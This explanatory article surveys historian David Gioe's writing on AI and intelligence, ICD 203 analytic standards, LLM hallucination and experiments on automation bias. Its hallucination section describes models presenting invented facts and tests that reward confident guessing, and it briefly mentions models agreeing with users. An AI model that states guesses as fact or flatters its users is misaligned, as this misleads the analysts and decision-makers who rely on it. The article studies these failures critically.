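# David Gioe on generative AI and the future of intelligence analysis

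## Who is David Gioe, and what do intelligence analysts do?

David V. Gioe is a historian of intelligence and a former CIA officer who writes about military judgement and technology, including artificial intelligence. Intelligence analysts turn collected information into judgements that help officials make decisions. Their work is mostly reading and writing. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, can do much of both, but intelligence professionals disagree about how much of the judging it should also do.

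### Gioe's career

Gioe joined the FBI's National Security Division in 2001 and worked on economic espionage, then counterterrorism. In 2003 he moved to the CIA as an analyst in its Counterterrorist Center. He later qualified for field work and served several tours in the Middle East and Europe as an operations officer, helping to supply the intelligence that analysts use. These details come from an older profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. The profile also lists his Navy posts. Two were in analytic organisations: the Office of Naval Intelligence, and the Joint Analysis Center at RAF Molesworth in England, where he headed a department. He also held operational posts. In 2015 he deployed to the Horn of Africa as a task force's director for human intelligence and counterintelligence, and as a reservist he served with the Defense Intelligence Agency's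 attaché service.

According to his King's College London profile, *David V Gioe*, he is now Visiting Professor of Intelligence and International Security there. From 2021 to 2025 he was a British Academy Global Professor at King's. His project, outlined in the British Academy's *Professor David Gioe*, was on how state intelligence services use social media to shape what people believe. Before that he was a tenured historian at West Point, the US Army's academy. He also directs studies at the Cambridge Security Initiative. Profiles disagree on whether he is still a History Fellow at West Point's Army Cyber Institute. An undated author note at Engelsberg Ideas, *David Gioe, Michael Goodman & David Schaefer*, lists the post as current, while GNSI, a security institute at the University of South Florida, lists it as past. King's does not list it, so he has probably left. Most of his books are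 histories, but in December 2025 the Modern War Institute at West Point published an article on AI and command that he wrote with Antonio Salinas.

### One question, from the president's desk and back

Officials describe intelligence work as a cycle. The US Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five, omitting evaluation. Its cycle begins and ends with the same policymaker, who reads the answer and may ask more questions.

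Outsiders rarely see how intelligence agencies answer a real question, but the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) reconstructs one case. On 6 December 2016, President Obama asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, what Russia had done to influence that year's presidential election. The review needs some care as a source because John Ratcliffe, President Trump's CIA director, ordered it, the subject is highly political, and the CIA did not coordinate the text with other agencies. The reviewers judged the overall assessment defensible and mainly criticized one finding, that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Trump win.

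**Collection** came first, before Obama had asked his question. Agencies gather information from human sources, intercepted signals, imagery and open publications. The 2016 assessment cited 173 reports from the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, along with 74 citations from open sources. The report that mattered most for the "aspired" finding dated from July, five months before Obama asked.

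**Processing** turns raw material into something an analyst can use. Staff decode messages, translate broadcasts and put a human source's account into a standard form with some context. Even this step requires interpretation. A senior operations officer said of one clause in the July report that "five people read it five ways." The reviewers went back to the raw intelligence and concluded that the drafters had chosen the best-supported reading.

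In the **analysis** stage, the drafters had to reach a judgement. *A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA's manual of analytic techniques, lists the standing difficulties as incomplete and ambiguous information, adversaries who conceal their intentions, and the limits of the human mind. All three arose in the 2016 case. Apart from the July report, the "aspired" finding rested on the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and on the inference that denigrating Hillary Clinton in a two-person race meant supporting her opponent. The reviewers called that inference plausible. Some credible reports suggested that Putin was more ambivalent about who won, but the drafters left them out and did not set out any rival explanation.

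They also had to say how sure they were. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" in the finding, a label reserved in the assessment's annex for good information from multiple sources. The NSA had only "moderate" confidence, and the CIA reviewers agreed with the NSA. The agencies had the same facts but disagreed about how much they could rely on one report.

**Review** normally takes place before an assessment is released. Analysts from other agencies read the draft, object, and ask for changes, a process called coordination. A formal assessment can take months. In 2016 the main authors had less than a week to draft and less than two days to coordinate, and most participants first saw the key report at or just before the only meeting. Reviewers worked from hand-carried paper copies and probably spent their time on wording and sourcing because they had no time for the argument. On 20 December,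 the authors learned that FBI leaders wanted to include the Steele dossier, a set of unsubstantiated reports by a former British intelligence officer. The CIA's senior Russia managers objected. Agency heads still put a summary in an annex and referred to it in the main text as support for the "aspired" finding.

The document was then **delivered** on 30 December. By that point it was finished intelligence, which means an assessment that has passed review and is ready for a policymaker or commander. More than 200 officials received the most highly classified version.

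Evaluation can continue for years afterwards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 US intelligence organisations, evaluates hundreds of finished products, surveys thousands of analysts and managers each year, and reports the results to Congress, according to the US Intelligence Community. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products from the previous decade because they fell short of standards for tradecraft and political independence. This was the leadership's own judgment, and the announcement does not detail each product's faults.

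### The standards analysts write to

Analytic tradecraft is the trade's name for the methods and standards that analysts use to weigh sources, test explanations and state uncertainty. For US agencies the governing text is Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, which ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out in its current form, with later amendments. (A first version dates from 2007.) Under it, analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources. The fifth requirement is that each product apply nine tradecraft standards:

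1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, including possible deception.
2. Express uncertainty and explain what causes it.
3. Keep the underlying information separate from the analyst's assumptions and judgements.
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations.
5. Address what matters to the reader, and the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain whether the judgement has changed since earlier products, and why.
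8. Make accurate judgements, without dodging hard ones for fear of being wrong.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

The second standard comes with a fixed vocabulary. An analyst who expresses a likelihood has to use these terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
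| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support the analyst's judgement. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads. To stop readers from confusing the two, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

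An invented example shows what this means on the page. Here is a judgement that fails:

> We have high confidence that Country A will probably move against Country B soon.

It breaks the one-sentence rule. "Move against" could mean an invasion or a trade embargo, "soon" has no date, and the reader learns nothing about the sources or about what else might explain them. A version that meets the standards is longer:

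> Country A's army is unlikely to cross the border in the next 30 days. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. Satellite images show two brigades near the border without the fuel or field hospitals that an attack would need, and one source with second-hand access describes an exercise that ends on the 20th. We assume that Country A has not hidden supplies nearby; if it has, an attack could come with little warning. The exercise could be cover for an invasion, and we would raise the likelihood if medical units arrived. An attack would endanger US trainers in Country B. Last week we judged an attack very unlikely, but a second brigade has since arrived.

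The second version could still turn out wrong. But a commander who reads it knows what it is based on and what to watch for, and a reviewer can check each part.

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 scale, and proposes cutting its seven bands to four. The complaint that the scale demands precision to within five percentage points seems overstated, since "unlikely" and "likely" each cover 25 points. The claim that analysts rarely use the scale is harder to dismiss, though it rests on one person's recollection. The former analyst also suggests asking an AI model for a probability and comparing it with the analysts' own.

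### How a language model produces text, and why some of it is false

The AI model in that suggestion is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to requests. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, an algorithm adjusts those strengths whenever the model makes a mistake. The basic training task for most LLMs is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. To answer a request, the model calculates which pieces of text are likely to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model cannot look up whether what it writes is true unless developers connect it to a search tool or database.

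Older machine learning systems that sort images often use neural networks, as LLMs do. Early layers detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine them into patterns such as faces. Their output is more limited than an LLM's. An image classifier picks from a fixed list, such as "tank", "truck" or "neither", and a pattern detector flags a payment or a ship's course as unusual. Either can be wrong, but the error is a wrong label on a particular item, which an analyst can examine. An LLM can produce any text, including a well-written paragraph that cites a nonexistent report.

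That failure is usually called hallucination, which means that a model presents a false statement or invented source as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Hallucinations can also contradict material in the request. The same model was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three in ten separate trials. For an analyst, the first error resembles an invented source, and the second resembles a summary that misstates the original document.

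Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns the initial training on text. Suppose that someone used the model merely to sort statements into valid and invalid. Kalai and colleagues prove that, when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and leaving aside a small correction for how well the model's probabilities match the training text,

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting.

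Writing is harder than sorting, so a model will also get wrong in writing whatever it cannot sort. Birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage should hallucinate on at least a fifth of them, even if the training text contains no errors.

The second part is about grading. Developers refine models and compare them on tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points more on average than "I don't know", so optimising for such tests favours confident guesses. This is nearly the reverse of ICD 203, where an analyst who presents a guess as a confident statement breaks the second standard. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to stop penalising expressions of uncertainty.

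It is not yet known whether better grading would be enough. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on every possible input. It also attributes some hallucination to the human feedback that developers use to refine models, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as hallucination, which is a stricter test than an analyst needs, because a model that declined to answer whenever it lacked grounds would still be usable. There is also evidence that larger models have fairly reliable internal signals of their own uncertainty. But as of early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that existing techniques could not cut failures to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

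### Automation bias

A false sentence does little harm if the analyst catches it, but analysts may miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces this idea, which is much older than LLMs, through a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed over-reliance to limited attention, since people give less of it to checking a system they expect to be right. Unlike a cockpit warning light, an LLM also gives fluent explanations that make its answers more believable.

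An analyst with two days to coordinate a draft has little attention to spare. Suppose an LLM summarises forty reports and leaves out the two that contradict the rest. The summary reads well and every sentence is accurate, so checking it line by line won't reveal the omission. To find it, the analyst has to go back to the forty reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

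## What has Gioe argued about AI and human judgement?

Gioe has written about automation bias in an article on military commanders, but he does not seem to have published one on generative AI in intelligence analysis. His main subjects are human intelligence (information from people, including spies), the history of the British and American intelligence services, and disinformation. His profile at King's College London's intelligence centre (KCSI, *David Gioe*) lists commentary from autumn 2026 on Russia and on intelligence cooperation among Western allies.

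Gioe has also discussed how AI might change the role of intelligence operatives, in "Artificial Intelligence and it's Effect on the Future of Spycraft", a 2024 episode of the podcast *At the Boundary*. In October 2025, he and Tony Manganello published "Smart new world", a journal article on what digital advances mean for clandestine human intelligence.

Two co-written articles come closer to analysis. In *Intelligence in the Cyber Era*, Gioe, Goodman and Stevens (2020) discuss machine learning in analysis, but they wrote before LLMs were in wide use. "The End of Audacity?", by Antonio Salinas and Gioe, covers LLMs, but its subject is command in battle. It first appeared on 24 December 2025, and the Modern War Institute (2026) reprinted it a month later in a collection on AI and autonomous weapons. The views in both articles belong to all their authors, not to Gioe alone.

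### Three gambles

Salinas and Gioe fear that armies which rely on AI advice will lose the willingness to take the large risks that sometimes win wars. They grant that the technology is useful, comparing thinking and writing without AI tools to shooting a rifle without a scope. They also accept that a staff with AI can plan with far more speed and understanding than experienced officers looking at a map. But they worry about cases where a commander wants to take a gamble that the software recommends against.

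Salinas and Gioe begin with the Battle of Marathon in 490 BCE, where about 10,000 Athenians and allies faced more than 20,000 Persians, who had just taken another Greek city. The Athenians held the high ground and could have stayed there. Instead they charged, reached the Persian line before the enemy could make proper use of arrows and cavalry, and broke it. Salinas and Gioe write that any AI decision tool would have shown the charge in red, as a high risk with a low chance of success.

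Salinas and Gioe think that a modern AI system would have advised Colonel Joshua Chamberlain to withdraw from Little Round Top at Gettysburg in July 1863. Chamberlain had barely 350 men of the 20th Maine to defend the hill, which was at the end of the Union line, and orders to hold it "at all hazards". After repeated Confederate attacks, his men had almost no ammunition left, and he ordered them to charge downhill with bayonets. The opposing commander thought Union reinforcements had arrived, and the Confederate attack collapsed.

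Salinas and Gioe's last case is D-Day. Storms in the Channel threatened the landing of 156,000 troops in June 1944, and many staff officers wanted to wait. Eisenhower knew that delay was risky too, since the secret might leak and the Germans were strengthening their defences. When Allied forecasters found a break of about 36 hours in the weather, he went ahead. Salinas and Gioe argue that software that assessed probabilities would "probably" have advised delay, because it could not have measured the harm hesitation would do.

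They give two reasons why software could restrain a commander who is free to ignore its recommendations. The first is automation bias, which they expect to be stronger when time is short. The second is fear of blame. If a commander overrides the software and the operation fails, the inquiry will find a record showing that the machine gave it, say, a one in five chance of success. Other officers will notice what happens to that commander's career. Over time, officers will consider fewer risks reasonable, making the army more predictable and easier to beat.

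The argument from blame is the more convincing of the two, because it applies even to a commander who is sure that the software is wrong. It also leads to what Salinas and Gioe call the deeper issue, responsibility. An algorithm can't be held responsible for a defeat, but if an institution treats the machine's recommendation as the default, officers may come to feel that the system has validated their decisions and stop feeling that the decisions are their own.

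### Would AI have advised against them?

Salinas and Gioe assert what AI would have recommended in these battles, but they did not test the cases on a model. The details they give often support the opposite conclusion.

D-Day is the clearest example. Eisenhower went ahead because he had a better forecast. The Germans lacked weather data from the Atlantic, their meteorologists expected the storm to last for days, and Rommel went home for his wife's birthday. The side with the better analysis made the bolder decision. This fits Salinas and Gioe's later point that AI may sometimes encourage audacity by giving commanders the confidence to accept a risk. They add that uncertainty has often produced paralysis.

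At Marathon, software that only counted soldiers would have favoured the Persians. But Salinas and Gioe themselves mention the Greeks' strong formation and superior equipment, and the Persians' light armour. A model could take all of these facts into account, and they favour fighting at close quarters.

At Little Round Top, software's recommendation would have depended on the goal it was given. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withdrawal would save most of the regiment nine times in ten but always lose the hill. Staying put without ammunition would hold the hill one time in ten, and a charge would hold it three times in ten. Software would recommend withdrawal if it ranked the options by the regiment's survival, but the charge if it ranked them by the chance of holding the hill. Chamberlain's orders had already made holding the hill the goal, and by Salinas and Gioe's own account he reasoned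 that attacking was the only way to do it.

They come close to saying this themselves. They write that algorithms reflect the priorities of the institutions that build them, and that an army that values protecting its troops above completing the mission will build different software from one that rewards initiative. This is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that machines cannot recognise when a risk becomes an opportunity, because people can change the software's priorities if those are the problem.

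Salinas and Gioe describe LLMs as designed to favour options with higher success rates. That describes some planning software, but an LLM predicts text and has no built-in preference for safe battle plans. Its training data probably also includes a lot of admiring writing about Chamberlain. If it has learned to agree with its users, it might encourage rash and timid commanders equally. Researchers could test this, but they would have to use obscure or disguised battles because the training data will include the outcomes of famous ones.

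A staff could also ask the model for surprising options or for the best case for the charge, though Salinas and Gioe don't discuss this. It would help when planners have considered too few possibilities, but it would do little about blame, because the unfavourable odds would still be on file after a defeat.

The choice of cases also weakens the argument, because three famous victories can't show that boldness is worth the risk. That would require counting the gambles that failed as well, and comparing them all with what cautious commanders achieved in similar positions. Salinas and Gioe acknowledge survivorship bias and list Gallipoli, Operation Market Garden and Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union as audacious failures, but they don't follow through on what this implies. If most long shots lose, software that led commanders to abandon them would prevent a few celebrated victories and a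 larger number of disasters. Salinas and Gioe reply that nobody needed AI to see that the failed plans rested on unrealistic assumptions. That may be true, but the plans went ahead anyway, and a tool that made those assumptions harder to ignore might have helped.

Their argument also assumes that the machine's odds are roughly right. They say that it will miss the moment for audacity "not because the probabilities are wrong" but because such moments defy calculation, and they do not discuss hallucination. Lipsky, whose essay appears just before theirs in the Modern War Institute collection, has nearly the opposite worry, that models are overconfident. A model might fill the gaps in incomplete reports with a familiar pattern and confidently predict an enemy move that a sergeant on the spot can see is not happening, and an officer who trusts it could be too bold.

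### What Salinas and Gioe recommend

They make three proposals. The first is that AI systems should show their uncertainty, including confidence intervals, assumptions and gaps in the data, as "a good intelligence professional" might. ICD 203 already requires something similar of analysts. This is hard to do with an LLM, because it can fluently state a confidence interval that has no sound basis. Designers would need to check stated confidence against results.

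Salinas and Gioe also argue that military education should teach officers when and how to disagree with a machine, but they don't specify how to teach this. Lipsky proposes that the army deliberately give leaders faulty models during exercises and grade them on whether they notice that the battlefield on the screen differs from the one in front of them. Officers would also learn to plan without AI before planning with it, and would have to requalify in planning without it throughout their careers.

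Salinas and Gioe's last proposal is that institutions reward informed risk-taking and honest failure, because officers will conform to the software's advice if promotion boards and reviews punish them for departing from it. This is the most important of the three proposals because it deals directly with blame, but it is also the hardest to carry out. A reviewer who knows how a battle ended will struggle to judge the decision only on what the commander knew beforehand, and an army that excuses every failed gamble as honest will encourage recklessness.

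### From commanders to analysts

Salinas and Gioe write only about command, so applying their argument to analysts is an inference, but some of it carries over easily. An analyst who rejects an AI-generated assessment and turns out to be wrong could face the same awkward inquiry as the commander. If an agency treated the AI's draft as the default, it would also be less clear who had made the judgement. The remedies carry over too, since analysts can practise spotting bad output and managers can protect those who give good reasons for disagreeing.

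Audacity is less useful in intelligence analysis than in command. A commander's boldness can change the odds, and the charge at Little Round Top worked partly because it was so unexpected that the enemy misread it. But if Country A is not planning an invasion, a bold forecast of one doesn't change that fact and is simply wrong. Analysts need to be willing to report an unpopular or unlikely conclusion when the evidence supports it, and to say how unlikely it is.

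### Is AI a revolution in intelligence?

The 2020 article deals with intelligence agencies directly. Gioe and his co-authors, Michael Goodman and Tim Stevens, asked whether the "cyber" era of networked computers had brought about a revolution in intelligence or only the latest stage in its evolution. They took three tests from the work of the political scientist Lucas Kello. A revolution would have to:

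1. change the nature and practice of intelligence work rapidly;
2. disrupt the whole system;
3. reorder the intelligence capabilities of the world's states.

They concluded that the cyber era had passed none of these tests, and that it had brought a revolution in technology but not in intelligence. They judged the changes to be large but gradual. Smaller states and non-state groups had gained new abilities, but none had displaced the leading intelligence powers through these alone.

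Their evidence is mostly historical. They discuss five technologies: radio, aircraft and satellite reconnaissance, programmable computers, electro-optics (including lasers and fibre-optic cables) and the internet. Each brought new kinds of information, which agencies learned to fit into their existing work. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, for example, advanced aerial photography was most useful when combined with reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West who could explain what the missiles did.

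Large volumes of data are not new either. Gioe and colleagues cite an estimate that British codebreakers deciphered an average of 39,000 German Enigma messages a month in 1941, and 90,000 a month later in the war. A tunnel under Berlin gave Britain and the United States about half a million Soviet telephone calls in under a year during the 1950s. Modern volumes are far larger. According to press accounts, the NSA was collecting 200 million text messages a day in 2011. But Gioe and colleagues saw no sign that useful intelligence grew in proportion to the data, and they thought quality mattered more than quantity. They allowed that AI might change this.

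They gave false positives as a practical reason for caution. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 of those 200 million daily messages matter, and that a filter catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. Analysts would receive about 201,000 messages a day, but only about one in 200 would matter. The filter would remove 99.9% of the messages and still leave more than the analysts could check. Gioe and colleagues also warned that developers can unintentionally build their own biases into an algorithm, and that machine learning may then reinforce those biases.

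They argued for combining analysts with algorithms and not being "seduced" by the promises of big data. Machines find correlations, they wrote, while people provide insight into causes. That was a reasonable division of labour for the pattern-finding software of the time, but it is out of date for LLMs, which will propose causes, rival explanations and a draft assessment on request. The explanations may be bad, but the analyst now has to judge a full argument rather than just interpret a pattern.

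The tests for a revolution are open to objection as well. The third is very demanding, because AI could transform how every leading agency worked and still fail the test if the same countries stayed in front. Analysts whose jobs had changed completely might still call that a revolution. "Rapid" is also vague, as Gioe and colleagues give no number of years. They ended, however, by suggesting that the intelligence revolution might be "yet to come". They thought public concern and legal limits had slowed Western agencies down, while authoritarian states had shown no such restraint and might close the gap.

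Gioe's later work with Salinas largely keeps to this view. They call AI the latest stage in a long effort to correct the weaknesses of human judgement, and expect it to change the character of war but war to remain a human activity. They do not return to the three tests, and they emphasise a different danger. In 2020 the concern was that AI was likely to waste analysts' time with false leads, and accountability was treated mainly as a matter of law and political oversight. By 2025 the concern was that AI's advice was good enough that people might stop questioning it, and accountability was treated as a matter of whether a commander still felt responsible for the decision.

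Gioe does not say in either article whether agencies will need fewer analysts. The 2020 advice to combine people and algorithms implies that agencies will still employ analysts, but Gioe and his colleagues do not estimate how many, or say which parts of the job people should keep doing if software becomes able to do them well.

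## Does AI make analysts' judgements better or worse?

In one small experiment on an intelligence task, people with an AI tool produced better assessments than people without one. But experiments in other fields show that wrong advice from a machine can make skilled people much less accurate. Researchers have rarely tested working analysts, so most of the evidence comes from cadets, doctors and the general public.

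### How well LLMs do analysts' work

In an early study of this question, *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence*, Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023) gave several analytic tasks to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. One was an analysis of competing hypotheses on whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. In this technique, an analyst lists rival explanations and marks in a matrix whether each piece of evidence is consistent with them. GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, so the researchers supplied background on the war. The model proposed three hypotheses, filled in the matrix and concluded that Russia would most likely use the weapons only as a bargaining tool. The researchers likened the result to a first draft by an entry-level analyst.

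GPT-4 also turned news articles into short memos, though the researchers could give it only two articles at a time. It was useful as a devil's advocate on the Iran section of the US intelligence agencies' 2023 threat assessment, where its output included criticism of vague wording about cyber capabilities and a request for a timeline for a nuclear weapon. It was less effective at playing an extremist cornered by police, and its answers were shallow until the researchers added details such as a nearby officer and a dog. It also had trouble extracting social networks. Coulthart and colleagues warned analysts not to use it as a source of facts because it hallucinates.

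Later models can process far more text at once, so the test is now mostly of historical interest. It also had no comparison group. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly assigned 30 participants to work with or without an AI tool called deepCOM. Everyone had to brief a commander on the 2017 sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using the same 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest were decoys that contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". Participants answered questions, cited a source for each answer, and then judged how likely various propositions were.

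The group with deepCOM gave better assessments under time pressure, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. Its members were no more confident in their sources. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and one of the researchers worked for the tool's maker. DeepCOM also combined search, summaries and automatic tagging of names and places, so the advantage may have come mainly from finding the right articles faster. Nitzl and colleagues saw limits to AI where information is ambiguous or contradictory, which is common in intelligence. They also report that deepCOM's summariser mainly cuts parts of sentences. With other settings, the model added too much from its training data.

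According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), John Borek and Seth Marcotte used ODNI's tradecraft scale to rate what Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot wrote on their own, and compared it with human analysts' work. The models scored highest on alternatives, relevance and clear argument. They struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgements. A clear argument makes readers trust a draft, but they need the information the models handled poorly to judge how far to trust it.

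In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on the daily work of cyber threat analysts: sorting 488 articles by relevance, following leads through 55 web pages and drafting a report. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reports that no model met the standard working analysts need, and contrasts this with an earlier test in which GPT-4o beat human experts on structured knowledge. Newer models may well do better on both tests, but a high score on factual questions is weak evidence that a model can write a usable report.

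### Reviewing a fluent draft

Suppose an analyst reads an AI draft before the reports it is based on. The draft shapes what they look for in the reports. After the first few claims check out, checking the next one seems less worthwhile. With a deadline approaching, the analyst checks only what looks odd, and a false sentence in a fluent draft doesn't look odd. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) describes the danger that such a sentence gets even less scrutiny if it matches what the analyst already expected. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

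A run of correct answers can lead people to trust an AI too much. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' from 79.7% to 19.8%. These results show that expertise helps but may not be enough to prevent these errors. The AI was simulated and was wrong unusually often, so the figures don't predict error rates in hospitals.

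The best-known experiments on national security used simpler advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, most participants saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge produces overconfidence in AI. But the advice was randomly right or wrong, so switching was not always a mistake.

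Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier trials, including those where the advice was right, and the survey respondents did so in 9.0%. For trials where the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. They report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. This probably overstates distrust, since the number of trials suggests that they counted people as rejecting advice when they kept an answer the AI agreed with.

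The result gives some hope that training helps, although the cadets may have differed from the public in other ways, and the surveys were three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The task was also easier to check than an intelligence draft, because participants had a guide to the aircraft's features. It measured only errors of commission, so it didn't test whether cadets would notice that a summary had left out a contradictory report.

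A newer randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did use LLM advice. The doctors had AI training and were free to ignore the model. Those who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. Those whose advice contained errors scored 14 percentage points lower, and their accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. The trial compared good advice with bad advice, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second. The result still suggests that AI training alone does not protect people from wrong advice.

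Other evidence suggests that experts do not always defer to AI. In another medical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had a chatbot's help, so the doctors do not seem to have simply copied it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the other nine used paid online workers with little reason to care about the answer. Analysts know their subjects and have reputations to protect, so they may do better than the general public.

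Much probably depends on how hard the output is to check. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort, or when they already liked AI. Linking each sentence to its source passage may therefore help more than another warning to be careful. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which adding an LLM's analysis to AI recommendations did not significantly improve decisions, but choosing which parts of the analysis to show did.

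### Does AI change how analysts think?

Debora Pfaff, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, argued in June 2026 that the danger goes beyond missed errors because generative AI influences an analyst's reasoning before there is any conclusion to check. Earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data, faster, while generative AI also suggests how to frame a problem and which explanations to consider. Pfaff expects analysts to give too much weight to confident prose and to drift towards mainstream interpretations. She also worries that junior analysts will have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them judgement.

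She supports her starting point with reasonable evidence, citing a study from her own university which found that intelligence work is a social process, and a theory that thinking is spread across people and their tools. Her claims about AI's effects on analysts are conjecture, since she reports no experiment that compares analysts with and without it. Her claim that AI cannot think rests partly on how a chatbot replies when asked, which is poor evidence because a model's description of itself may only reflect its training.

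Some outside evidence supports her main concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their own opinions shifted towards the model's. The mentoring problem seems just as plausible but is harder to test, because the damage might take years to appear. In *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, Dover sees the analyst's role shifting to finding the machine's mistakes. If so, agencies will need people who learned to do the analysis themselves.

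### More summaries, fewer checks

Even if a model's accuracy stays the same, using it more can let more errors through. The number that pass is the number of summaries × the error rate × the share of errors that analysts miss. This illustration uses invented numbers:

| Situation | Summaries | Errors reaching the analyst | Share caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light use, 2% wrong | 200 | 4 | Half | 2 |
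| Heavy use, 2% wrong | 1,000 | 20 | A quarter | 15 |
| Heavy use, better model, 0.4% wrong | 1,000 | 4 | A quarter | 3 |
| Heavy use, 2% wrong, automated check removes 80% of errors | 1,000 | 4 | A quarter | 3 |

In the second row the agency has five times as many summaries but more than seven times as many undetected errors. That might still be worthwhile if the other 800 reports would have gone unread and one of them contained a warning, but not if a single error supported a decision to attack.

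A better model would help a great deal, because only four errors would get through even if analysts stopped checking altogether. They might well check less, since Kahn and colleagues note that past research found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. The remaining errors could also be the hardest to spot and the most easily believed.

Automated checking works best when the checker has something definite to verify. Agachan (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had teams of AI agents write reports on 43 laptops, once with a manager agent that could send work back and once without. The first drafts were equally good, but revision made the managed teams' reports worse, so the teams without a manager ended up with clearer and more useful ones. Agachan concludes that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work, but does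 harm when the manager can only offer feedback. A second model that checks the first one's work might therefore be good at confirming that a cited report gives a brigade's location, but much less useful for judging whether the brigade is preparing to invade. It would also miss any errors it shared with the first model.

### Who answers for a wrong assessment?

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government analyst who wrote the paper at Harvard's Belfer Center, observes that ICD 203 does not explicitly address technology. He proposes adding a requirement that analysts who use generative AI rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

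This is a sensible rule, but it is only fair if analysts have time to follow it. Someone who must approve 1,000 summaries and has time to check 50 can't take meaningful responsibility for the rest. The managers who set that workload should also answer for the failure. Kahn and colleagues similarly treat it as an organisational fault, not an individual's bias, when military procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

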